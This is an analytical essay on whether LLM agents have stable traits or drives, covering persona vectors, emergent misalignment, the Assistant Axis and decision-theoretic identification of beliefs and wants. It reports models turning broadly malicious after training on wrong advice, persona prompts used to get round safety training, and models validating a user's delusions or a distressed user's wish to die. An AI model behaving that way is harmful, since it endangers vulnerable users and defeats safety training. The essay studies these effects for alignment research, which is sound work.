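In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how models behave in ordinary work. They collected 345,667 public records of AI agents doing tasks like fixing software, browsing the web and answering customers, and analysed a sample of 27,803 from 80 models. A language model labelled what the agent was doing at each step, such as planning, reasoning or retrieving information, and a standard word-counting program measured the agent's language. Together, these methods produced 318 features for each record.

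Next they adjusted every feature for the average effect of the task and of the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. They kept a feature only if it passed three tests. It had to be stable when they split a model's records on a task in half, the differences between models had to carry over from one task to another, and models had to differ enough on it. This left 79 features, in which factor analysis found six factors:

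| Source of the features | Factors | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | Planful, deliberate | 78% |
| How the agent writes | Talkative, responsible, energetic, absolutist | 71% |

A planful model, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, states what it will do next at almost every step. GPT-5.1, the least planful, tends to do the task without stating a plan. The names can mislead, since "responsible" means writing as if alongside the reader, often using "we", "you" and "please".

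These factors are quite stable. Zhao and colleagues repeated the procedure 12 times, leaving out a different type of task each time. They compared the loadings using a similarity score, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.95 or more conventionally counts as the same factor. Planful and deliberate reappeared every time, with scores of at least 0.97. The language factors were less reliable: their number ranged from three to six, and the score for absolutist fell to 0.61 without the software engineering tasks.

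The 78% is less impressive than it looks because many of the features overlap by definition. For example, a model that plans at nearly every step will score high on the separate features for how often planning follows evaluation, reflection and more planning. The labels are also unreliable. On 56 steps that a person also labelled, agreement beyond chance was only 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Averaging over thousands of steps would remove most random errors but not systematic ones, such as consistently labelling "let me check" as a plan.

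Zhao and colleagues call these factors traits, and I think that's right, since their method looks for stable differences between models. This makes it good at finding traits, but it would also make it miss most drives. Suppose every model became much more cautious on tasks that involve other people's money. A drive might well cause this, but the adjustment for tasks would subtract the change because it is an average effect of the task. If only some models became cautious on those tasks, this caution would tend to fail the test of carrying over to other tasks.

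The factors also describe how agents work rather than what they want. An agent that plans a lot might do so to please the user, to avoid mistakes, or because its training rewarded visible plans.

### Varying the context within one model

Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025), in *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, did vary the context of a single model. They gave GPT-4 the biographies of 310 invented people and had it rate each of them, in the first person, on 1,710 adjectives. This is a table of many contexts by many measures, and no single factor dominated it. In their five-factor solution, the largest explained 4.84% of the variation and all five together explained 19.54%, much like the study of real people that they were copying. (They had first adjusted for differences in how the characters used the rating scale, which may have removed part of a general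 factor.)

However, these are self-descriptions. An invented accountant who claims to be "tidy" will probably also claim to be "organised", because those words appear together in the text GPT-4 learned from. Self-descriptions may also be a poor guide to behaviour. Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between how energetic models were at work and how extraverted they said they were. The results also depend on the choice of contexts. Mercer and colleagues cite an earlier study in which using a second set of characters changed the correlations between traits.

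*The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports a similar analysis of activations, averaged for each of the hundreds of roles that three models played. Depending on the model, between 4 and 19 components captured 70% of the variation between roles. Roles therefore vary along several dimensions within each model, although differences in activations do not necessarily change what the model chooses.

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) built steering directions for autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk-taking and deference, added each to one Qwen model, and measured its effect on five behaviours in 50 scenarios. All five directions mainly affected whether the model acted on its own or turned to the user. Yap concludes that they reflect one "agency axis" rather than five traits.

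I'm sceptical that shared reversals show a single drive, because some of the agreement is built into the measures. Yap scored autonomy as 1 if the model never asked the user anything, and deference as 1 if it ever did. The two scores are therefore always opposite and could not have varied independently in any experiment.

It is also odd that all five steering directions reduced requests for help, including the one for deference. In the unsteered model, requests for help made up 78% of tool calls, so almost any disturbance might have reduced them. Adding random directions of the same size would test this. If they reduced the requests just as much, the axis would reflect general disturbance rather than a disposition to act alone.

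*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the evidence needed for the argument. The researchers studied 24 traits, including cooperation, narcissism, power-seeking and a tendency to claim sentience. They raised one trait at a time and measured all 24, using log-odds of a judge's scores. To raise a trait, they used an instruction in the system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, training on 50 examples, or reinforcement learning with the judge's score as the reward. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, received all four treatments. Its results for the instructions and for the examples in prompts each form a table of contexts by behaviours, with the model's weights held fixed.

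Raising one trait often affected others. For instance, training a model to be cooperative made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, and a model trained to claim sentience often became more power-seeking. But these side effects were typically about a quarter as large as the effect on the intended trait. A factor analysis found three clusters of traits, which together accounted for about half of the variation. This is some evidence against a single axis underlying all the traits, though few people would expect narcissism and cooperation to share a drive.

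The side effects also depended on the method. In Qwen3.5-9B, the side effects of putting examples in the prompt correlated at only 0.16 with those of training on examples of the same trait. If raising a trait meant activating one internal variable that also controls other behaviours, the side effects should look similar however the researchers raised it. (In the version of the model without chat training, the correlation was 0.67, so the mismatch isn't universal.)

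Hunter and colleagues also found that the model changes in a characteristic way whichever trait they target. They call this change drift. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift moved the model towards its base version, which has no chat training.

Drift matters for the argument about drives because a change that accompanies every intervention is itself a common axis. Perhaps anything new in the depot unsettles the courier, who then takes more risks. The clock, the music and the nickname would then all increase risk-taking, but so would a new carpet. To detect this, an experimenter needs interventions with no target, such as an irrelevant instruction of the same length, and should subtract their average effect from every row.

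The instructions Hunter and colleagues used to raise traits aren't quite the right kind of cue either, because an instruction to be narcissistic specifies the behaviour it is meant to produce. The effect of the courier's clock on risk-taking needs explaining because the clock contains no reference to risk.

### The table that is missing

There doesn't yet seem to be a published factor analysis of the effects of many incidental cues on many behaviours within one language model. Järviniemi and colleagues' estimates have roughly the right structure for one, with 12 factors by 11 environments for each model, but many of the behaviours they measured are too rare to estimate the shifts precisely.

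A suitable table might have 30 cues and 20 behaviours. The cues should come from different families, such as time pressure, praise, background stories and formatting, and none should mention the behaviours. The definitions of the behaviours should not overlap, and the experimenter should record each behaviour as a choice between fixed options, so that a judge's scoring cannot create a common axis. Without a cue, the model should choose each option reasonably often.

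This is feasible. For a behaviour that occurs 30% of the time, 1,000 answers with a cue and 1,000 without it give a standard error of about 0.1 for the shift in log-odds. Testing 20 behaviours under 30 cues and a baseline would take 620,000 answers, about as many as Järviniemi and colleagues collected across 23 models. Adding a matched control for every cue would roughly double that number.

The table would have 600 cells, and a model with a single linear variable would have only 49 free numbers to fit them, so it could fail in 551 independent ways. Predicting new shifts would be an even better test than fitting the whole table. The experimenter could estimate the sensitivities of all 20 behaviours from 20 of the cues. For each of the other ten cues, the experimenter could estimate the cue's strength from three behaviours and use the model to predict the other 17 shifts. If the behaviours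 were separate habits that happened to agree on the first 20 cues, many of these predictions would probably be wrong.

If the predictions succeeded in several models, each analysed separately, they would support the common axis much more strongly than any comparison between models can. The variable might still be a belief rather than a drive, or only a convenient summary.

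## Persona directions inside language models

A table of cues and behaviours can show that the cues' effects share an axis, but researchers can also look inside a language model for the variable behind those effects. If a single variable were responsible, each cue would change it, and changing it directly would shift all the behaviours. Holding it fixed would stop the cues from affecting the behaviours.

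The best candidates so far are persona directions. A *persona* is the character, with its traits and preferences, that a language model's text expresses in a given context. A chatbot's usual persona is a helpful assistant, but the same model can write as a pirate or a swindler. A *persona direction* is a direction in the model's activations whose strength tracks and controls how much the model expresses a given persona or trait.

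### Extracting, monitoring and steering

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues devised a method for finding such directions, which they called *persona vectors*. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the method and use an adapted version of it. To find a vector for "evil", researchers:

1. write instructions that ask for the trait, and matching instructions that ask for its opposite;
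2. have the model answer the same questions under both, such as what to do about a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash;
3. have another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and discard the answers that fail;
4. average the activations at one layer over each answer and then over each set of answers, and subtract one average from the other.

To *monitor* the trait, they measure how far the model's current activation *h* extends along the resulting vector *v*:

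$$m = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Researchers steer a model with *v* as they would with any other direction, by adding a multiple of it to the model's activations. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report in *Where is the Mind?* that Chen's team extracted vectors for seven traits in two small models. The team used the vectors for evil, flattery and making things up to predict how a model's character would change after training on narrow data, and could also produce or suppress those changes by steering.

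An observer with an "appetite vector" for the courier could check directly whether the clock, the music and the nickname all raised the same reading. But the reading could be misleading, because subtracting one average from another always gives a single direction, even when the two sets of measurements differ in many ways.

If the instruction to be evil raises a model's cruelty by 3 and its theatricality by 4, along two perpendicular directions, the resulting vector points partly along each. The reading is then 0.6 times the cruelty plus 0.8 times the theatricality. A ghost story that raises only theatricality by 5 would add 4 to the reading, and an insult that raises only cruelty by 5 would add 3. Both would seem to activate "evil", even though they changed different traits.

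Steering shows that pushing along the direction is enough to change behaviour, which extraction can't show. It doesn't show that cues change behaviour through the same mechanism. Strong coffee might also make the courier take risky jobs, but the clock could still affect the courier in a different way.

Several different vectors may also steer equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that if some direction has no effect on a model's later layers, adding it to a steering vector doesn't change the output. For small pushes, infinitely many vectors therefore have the same effect. Because all those vectors change the later layers in the same way, they make it uncertain where the variable is but don't imply that there are several variables.

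Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared vectors from two extraction methods. For sentiment in a Llama model, the two vectors pointed more than 120 degrees apart, yet steering with either gave similar scores. This is less worrying than it would otherwise be, because two vectors that both failed to change sentiment would also give similar scores.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours. As they increased the strength, the intended trait first grew and then faded, while the answers became steadily less coherent. Steering did about as well as instructions for personality traits, with an average score of 90.8 out of 100 against 87.9, but it scored 51.4 against 89.1 for impersonating public figures such as Marie Curie. A single direction can apparently make a model more extraverted but can't make it impersonate Curie well, so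 an instruction to play her must change something else as well.

### Training on bad advice

Much of the interest in persona directions comes from emergent misalignment. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws, and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended this work in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, from health to car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to each.

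Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of the fields made it broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers didn't. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers had a similar effect, and the resulting models sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

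Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder* to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which in this case had 2.1 million entries. Researchers call these directions *features*, and many correspond to recognisable concepts.

The team ran GPT-4o on the same 44 questions before and after training it on bad advice, and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. They then steered the original model with each feature, keeping the strength low enough that at most 10% of answers were incoherent. Ten of the features controlled misalignment most strongly.

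The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text is most active in the speech of morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the models trained on bad data. The change in this feature alone separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many personas from the text it first trains on, and that later training on bad car advice strengthens a persona that would give such advice, so the model also takes on the rest of that persona's behaviour.

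The feature can also change before any misbehaviour appears. When only 5% of the training answers were wrong, the feature was noticeably more active, although the model still scored 0% for misalignment. A count of bad outcomes would not have shown the change, as with the music and the courier's bets.

### Different data, different features

So far this looks a lot like one internal variable that many kinds of training change and that in turn changes many behaviours. But Wang and colleagues also found good evidence against a single cause. Several of the other nine features involve sarcasm, and one involves understatement. Their directions are more similar to each other than those of random features, but not identical.

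The number of features is weak evidence for more than one variable, because a sparse autoencoder can split one variable into several features. The stronger evidence is that different training data activated the features in different proportions, which violates the product rule for a single linear variable. Obviously wrong advice mainly activated the features for satire and for sarcasm in fiction, while subtly wrong advice activated the one for understatement.

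The models' behaviour also varied, with those trained on obviously wrong advice giving more satirical or absurd answers. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas steering with a satire feature could cause factual errors. No trained model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the effect of any single feature. A reasonable interpretation is that the toxic persona is a large shared component alongside several smaller ones, much as the EMERGE results suggested.

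Removing a direction is a stricter test than adding one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing one direction at every layer of a model cut its rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. So almost all of this model's misaligned answers depended on that direction.

Even so, the researchers warned that the model's representation of misalignment might have several dimensions. Taking away the courier's phone would stop both the risky jobs and the bets, but the phone isn't an appetite for big wins. Similarly, many kinds of misbehaviour might depend on the same direction, whatever causes them. The direction that training wrote into the network was almost perpendicular to the one whose removal worked, with a cosine of 0.04, so training seems to have affected the second direction only indirectly.

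Other models trained on different bad data have similar misalignment directions. However, in the work that *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* discusses, all of these models started from the same released network, so the similarity is not independent confirmation. Another network might respond differently to the same training.

These experiments also differ from the courier's case because training changes a model's weights, and the change remains after the training examples are gone. But context may have related effects. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature is also strongly active on prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by assigning it a persona. Beckmann and Butlin cite studies in which conversations containing risky financial advice, or facts about Hitler, made models behave maliciously without any further training.

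The same feature might therefore respond to both training and context. But a prompt full of reckless advice practically demonstrates the behaviour that follows, whereas a countdown clock contains no instruction for the courier to gamble.

### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis*, by Christina Lu, Jack Gallagher and colleagues, comes closer to the courier's case because the models' weights stay fixed and only the conversation changes. The team had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including analyst, ghost and jester. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five different instructions, giving 1,200 answers. The researchers kept the answers in which a judge saw the model playing the role at least partly, and averaged the activations from those answers to get a vector for each role.

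Capturing 70% of the variation in these vectors took 4 principal components for Gemma, 8 for Qwen and 19 for Llama. These are small numbers for a space with thousands of dimensions.

The first component had bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other. The roles had similar positions along it in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Agreement was weaker for the second component and weaker still for the third. When the models answered without a role, they were almost at the consultant end of the first component but nearer the middle of the others.

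Lu and colleagues defined the *Assistant Axis* by subtracting the average of the fully played roles from the average of the model's normal answers. At the middle layer of each model, the axis had a cosine of more than 0.71 with the first component. Subtraction would always produce some direction, but not necessarily one close to that component, so the similarity is better evidence for an important direction than extraction alone would be. The choice of roles could still have influenced both, since a list that includes consultants, ghosts and leviathans is likely to vary a lot between the ordinary and the fantastical.

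Steering had the expected effects. Models pushed away from the Assistant end more often took on a role completely, inventing names and life stories, and pushing them further often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Models pushed towards the Assistant end were less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a harmful persona.

### Persona drift

Lu and colleagues next tested how the models shifted during ordinary conversations. Other AI systems played the users, and each model had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. Conversations about coding and writing kept the models near the Assistant end, but those that resembled therapy or were about the nature of AI moved them steadily away from it, a shift the paper calls *persona drift*. This happened in all three models and with all three AI systems that played the users.

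They also grouped individual messages by where the model's next answer fell on the axis.

| Messages followed by answers far from the Assistant end | Messages followed by answers near the Assistant end |
|---|---|
| Pressing the model to reflect on how it works | Requests for a limited task, such as a checklist |
| Demanding to know what its experience is like | Technical questions |
| Asking for writing in a particular voice | Editing and refining text |
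| Revealing emotional distress | Practical how-to questions |

The messages on the left are quite different from one another, yet those from a distressed user and from a philosopher demanding to know what it is like to be a chatbot both moved the model in the same direction. None of the messages mentions the harmful behaviour that sometimes followed. In one conversation, Qwen encouraged a user's belief that they were discovering a new kind of mind, even after the user mentioned worried relatives. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

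A model's position on the axis also predicted harm in a larger experiment. The researchers opened 2,750 conversations with Qwen by assigning it a role and asking an unrelated question, then followed each opening with 440 different harmful requests. The further Qwen's first answer was from the Assistant end, the more often it complied with the harmful requests. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, but Qwen was more harmful as a demon. The axis seems to measure how far a model has moved from its usual character, and other dimensions must affect which character it becomes.

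Coding conversations may not be as safe as these results suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models from 10 organisations and found that some drifted substantially during long sessions as coding agents. The software compressed the history of these long sessions, but this didn't reliably reset the drift. The models changed mostly in their tone and in how they talked about themselves. *ContextEcho* measured only behaviour, so nobody knows whether these models moved along an Assistant Axis.

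### Capping the movement

To prevent drift, Lu and colleagues used *activation capping*, which leaves a model alone unless it moves too far from the Assistant end. If *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1, the rule is

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the current position on the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the model is at 3, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds 2*v* and moves the model back to 5. If the model is at 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

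The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers (46 to 53) and 16 of Llama's 80 (56 to 71). Both settings put τ at the 25th percentile of positions in a large sample of normal and role-playing answers. The researchers tested capping on 1,100 pairs, each combining a harmful request with a prompt telling the model to adopt a persona that would comply. Without capping, these prompts succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. A model that had complied 80% of the time would therefore still comply about a third of the time.

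The researchers also replayed the troubling conversations with capping switched on. Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusions, and Llama recognised the other user's messages as signs of serious distress.

This is the published evidence that most closely matches the argument from many cues to one drive. Very different conversations move a model along the same axis, and limiting that movement reduces the harm. But the support for these two claims comes mostly from different experiments. The 60% reduction in harm was measured on prompts that explicitly assign a harmful persona, while the evidence that limiting the movement helps in therapy-like or philosophical conversations comes from a few replayed examples.

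Capping may also do more than undo drift. The chosen value of τ is close to the average position of the models' normal answers, so if those answers are spread evenly around their average, capping moves about half of them too. Some of the reduction in harm might therefore come from making the models more like the Assistant than they normally are, which could help however the harmful prompt worked.

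A more direct test would hold the axis at its usual value and measure how much of a cue's effect remains. Suppose harmful answers rise from 2% to 30% when a user describes a personal crisis. An experimenter could replay the conversation while fixing the model's position on the axis at its value in a matched, calm conversation. If the rate fell to 4%, most of the effect would depend on the axis, whereas a fall to only 25% would mean that most of it did not. Repeating the test with random directions would show whether any disturbance of the same size reduces harmful answers as much, and repeating it with philosophical conversations would show whether both cues depend on the same axis.

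### One axis or many features

Even if the harm depends on the axis, the axis might summarise many separate changes. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare how Gemma-3-4B responds as the Assistant, as one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and as the writer of a story. They found between 108 and 225 features that distinguished these settings at each of three layers.

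The characters kept many of the Assistant's features. A feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for every character, including the dog. The characters became more distinct through successive layers, gaining features for their own subjects and ways of speaking.

Danilov and colleagues also found two features that help to switch the model from describing a character to speaking as one. One of these was active in only 4.3% of the Assistant's samples, but in at least 97.5% of samples for three of the characters and 45% for the teacher. For the Assistant, it was most often active when users expressed stress (up to 23% of samples) or anger (up to 16%). The Assistant then sometimes wrote stage directions or became theatrical. This fits the finding that emotional conversations cause drift, and suggests that a few features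 may cause much of it, though Danilov and colleagues don't think these two are the only ones responsible.

The shared axis could well reflect Thomson's bonds, many small components that together can imitate a single factor. A distressed user might activate one set of features and a philosopher another, and both sets might move the model away from the Assistant end of the axis. Researchers could check this by recording which features change in each kind of conversation. If the sets overlapped little, the axis would be only a convenient summary of separate effects.

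A lasting internal state would be harder to dismiss as a summary. Beckmann and Butlin tested for one in a conversation that had led Qwen to claim to be conscious. They left the text unchanged and shifted only the stored activations from Qwen's own earlier answers slightly towards the Assistant end. When asked who it was, Qwen then called itself a language model every time, whereas without the shift it called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten.

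So the model's earlier position does affect its later answers. This is a small experiment on one conversation, though, and Lu and colleagues' results suggest that the state doesn't last long by itself. The content of the latest user message alone explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the model's next position. Hunger is different, since a rat that hasn't eaten all day stays hungry when someone changes the subject. (The comparison isn't entirely fair, because each message in these conversations also reflected what had come before it.)

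Beckmann and Butlin also found that capping Qwen while it wrote its own answers made almost no difference to its position on the axis while it read the user's messages. They think the model uses the axis to represent the user while it reads. If so, averaging readings over a whole conversation mixes the model's representation of the user with its own persona.

### Other models and earlier training

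The first component was similar in all three of Lu and colleagues' models, but other persona directions vary more. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) extracted vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait "natural" if the model already showed it strongly, "steerable" if the vector could increase it from a lower level, and "intractable" if the method didn't work.

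Qwen and gpt-oss were both naturally resourceful, collaborative and goal-oriented, and nearly all the traits involved in being a therapist fell into the same categories in both models. General personality traits differed much more, with 16 of 19 steerable in Qwen but only 7 in gpt-oss.

The method found no vector for "evil" in gpt-oss because the model refused to produce evil examples. Zeng and colleagues instead extracted one from a version someone else had retrained to be less scrupulous. Adding this vector to the original model raised the average evil score to about 62 out of 100. Failing to extract a vector therefore doesn't show that the model lacks one.

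Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen with two vectors at a time, covering all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits. In 40 pairs, both traits became much weaker than when each was steered alone. This would be odd if the vectors all increased the same variable. However, they used the maximum strength for both vectors, and Bas and Novak's results show that steering too strongly can weaken even a single trait. Zeng and colleagues didn't test random vectors of the same size, so it's hard to tell how much of the interference is specific to the traits.

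To find out when persona directions first appear, Moskvoretskii and colleagues examined 17 versions of OLMo-3-7B saved during *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. They found usable directions after only 0.22% of pretraining. These early directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but many could still steer the finished chat model. Results for a second model, Apertus-8B, were broadly similar, although its earliest available version had already completed 1.4% of pretraining.

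This fits the idea that training on bad advice strengthens personas that already exist. The Assistant Axis also seems to start forming during pretraining. When Lu and colleagues used it to steer models that had only been pretrained, the models increasingly described themselves as helpful people such as therapists and consultants.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted the evil direction separately from descriptions of a character, from dialogue and from stories. They tested each vector on all three kinds of text, and it significantly increased evil behaviour in eight of the nine combinations. This is some evidence that different contexts share a variable for this one trait.

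Evil and humour are unlikely to be the same variable in OLMo-3, because their vectors developed at different times. The evil vector was close to full strength after about 12 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), while the humour vector had barely begun to work by the end of pretraining. The vectors for evil and impoliteness changed in parallel, so those two traits might share a variable.

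## How a shared change of belief produces the same reversals

A variable that many cues change, and that changes many behaviours, can as easily be a belief as a want. The courier example showed this for a single choice between two jobs, and it is also true of a whole effect matrix.

Suppose the depot has a rule against cutting through the park, and keeping the rule is worth 1 to the courier. Breaking it saves time and may earn a bonus worth *w*, which the courier expects with probability *p*, so breaking it is worth *w* × *p* on average. If *w* is 2 and *p* is 0.4, breaking the rule is worth 0.8 and the courier keeps it. If the clock makes the courier want the bonus more, raising *w* to 3, breaking the rule is worth 1.2 and the courier breaks it. If the music instead makes the courier more confident of getting the bonus, raising *p* to 0.6, breaking the rule is also worth 1.2 and the courier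 breaks it.

Now add a rule against leaving parcels without a signature and a rule against riding on the pavement, both of which the courier might break for the same bonus. Suppose the log-odds of breaking rule *j* are

$$b_j\,(wp - 1)$$

where the sensitivity *b* is 5 for the park, 2.5 for signatures and 1.25 for the pavement. On an ordinary day the courier cuts through the park 27% of the time. The clock and the music each raise this to 73%, and each shifts the log-odds of the three behaviours by 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5. Their rows in the effect matrix are identical, although the clock changes a want and the music changes a belief.

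In the earlier example, a single axis also reflected two causes, appetite and hurry, but a new cue, the dispatcher's foot-tapping, separated them. No new cue can do that here, because *w* and *p* affect these behaviours only through their product. Comparing AIC scores doesn't help either, because a model in which every cue changes *w* has as many parameters as one in which every cue changes *p* and fits equally well. To tell the two models apart, the observer needs to look at different behaviours.

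### Two choices that separate wants from beliefs

The observer could offer the courier an even-money bet, for a few dollars, that a colleague who has just cut through the park will get the bonus. The courier should accept if *p* is above 0.5, however much a bonus is worth. A bet on the courier's own bonus would be a worse test, because the courier could win by riding slowly. The observer could also offer the courier a choice between a guaranteed bonus and a day off worth 2.5. The courier should take the bonus if *w* is above 2.5, whatever *p* is.

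| | Ordinary day (*w* = 2, *p* = 0.4) | Clock (*w* = 3, *p* = 0.4) | Music (*w* = 2, *p* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut through the park? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bet on the colleague's bonus? | No | No | Yes |
| Certain bonus or day off? | Day off | Bonus | Day off |

If the observer can't offer a certain prize, a very likely one is nearly as good for telling appetite from optimism. Suppose one delivery offers an 80% chance of a small bonus, worth 1, and another offers a 10% chance of a large bonus, worth 8. Both are worth 0.8 on average. An appetite that makes every bonus worth 50% more raises both averages to 1.2. A change of belief couldn't raise the first average that far, because the 80% chance would have to become 120%. Optimism that added ten percentage points to each chance would raise the likely bonus to 0.9 and the long shot to 1.6. So if a cue affects near-certainties as strongly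 as long shots, it probably isn't working through optimism.

### When bets mislead

The bet measures the courier's belief only if a few dollars are worth the same to the courier whether or not the colleague gets the bonus. Suppose the colleague will buy everyone's drinks if the bonus comes, which would make cash half as useful to the courier. A courier who thinks the chance is 60% would then compare 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 with 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and decline the bet. The observer would wrongly conclude that the courier thinks the bonus is unlikely.

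Economists call this *state-dependent utility*, meaning that the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) discusses Mr Smith, whose wife needs a dangerous operation. If he thinks success and failure equally likely but would enjoy money half as much if she died, he will bet exactly like a man who puts the chance of success at two thirds. If nothing would matter to him after her death, he will bet like a man who thinks her death is impossible.

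In neither case do his bets contradict one another, so they give the observer no warning. (They would if her death made him more cautious about risk, because he would then seem to change his mind about the odds when the stakes changed.)

The problem is a general one. Let μ(*s*) be the probability that an agent gives to state *s*, and *u*ₛ(*x*) the value of outcome *x* in that state. An option *f* that yields *f*(*s*) in state *s* is then worth

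$$\sum_s \mu(s)\,u_s(f(s))$$

If we replace μ(*s*) with different non-zero probabilities μ̃(*s*) and multiply each *u*ₛ by μ(*s*)/μ̃(*s*), every term in the sum stays the same, and so does every choice. The courier's *w* × *p* is a simple case, since a *w* of 3 with a *p* of 0.4 gives the same product as a *w* of 2 with a *p* of 0.6.

The error can be large. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed but may recover. She is indifferent about paying $10,000 for insurance that pays out $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. But if money is worth 81 times as much to her when he is well enough to enjoy it with her, she must think he has a 10% chance. Leonard Savage, whose theory of rational choice is the standard way to infer beliefs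 from bets, admitted that the problem was serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

### Assumptions that restore identification

Savage's solution was to assume that outcomes have the same value in every state. This is often reasonable if the observer chooses the stakes well. A courier who has no interest in the colleague's luck will probably value a few dollars the same either way.

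Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, allowed values to depend on the state but also assumed that the agent's actual preferences are consistent with those it would have under a hypothetical probability distribution. If someone tells Mr Smith to suppose that the operation has a 70% chance of success, his choices under that supposition depend on how much he values money in each state, not on his own estimate of the chance. Once the observer knows those values, the observer can infer Mr Smith's beliefs from his ordinary bets.

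According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), this version doesn't guarantee a unique answer because it depends on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probabilities. A related system by Karni and Schmeidler does guarantee one. In their system, the agent compares lotteries over combinations of a state and a prize, such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded". *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) gives a general form, in which these preferences must agree with the agent's ordinary preferences once the state is fixed.

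Baccelli thinks any complete solution must go beyond actual choices in this way, and that doing so has a drawback. Nobody can choose between a world in which the operation has a 70% chance of success and one in which it has a 30% chance, so the observer must rely on what Mr Smith says he would prefer. An experimenter can easily put such questions to a language model by writing any probability into the prompt. But the model may not use the stated probability, and its answers about a hypothetical case may not match what it would do in a real one.

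Tsakas keeps to ordinary bets and adds a second uncertain fact, which he calls a *proxy*. Suppose the paralysed man is in a drug trial, with a 50% chance of receiving the drug and a 50% chance of a placebo. His wife doesn't care which he received once she knows whether he has recovered. Bets about the drug that count only if he recovers, or only if he doesn't, therefore avoid the problem, because money has a single value to her within each state.

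Suppose these bets show that she thinks there is an 80% chance he received the drug if he recovers and a 40% chance if he doesn't. If *r* is her overall probability that he recovers in the trial, then 0.8*r* + 0.4(1 − *r*) must equal 0.5, the chance that he received the drug, so *r* is 0.25. The probability that he recovers and received the placebo is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing by the 50% chance of the placebo gives 10%, her probability that he recovers without the drug.

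An observer of the courier could use any fact that affects the bonus but that the courier doesn't otherwise care about, such as which of two clerks is checking delivery times. The method still needs assumptions that choices can't confirm. The wife must not care about the drug itself, must believe the stated 50%, and must think the placebo does nothing. Tsakas argues that these assumptions are easier to defend than the assumption that she doesn't care whether her husband recovers.

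### Any behaviour fits any want

All these methods assume that the agent pursues what it wants reasonably well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and includes the agent's biases and mistakes. They ask whether an observer who knows what the agent would do in every situation can work out its reward function.

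An observer can't tell from behaviour alone what someone wants, because for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A courier who cuts through the park may want the bonus and plan sensibly, or may want to keep every rule and be completely incompetent at it. A courier who has no wants and follows fixed habits could also take that route.

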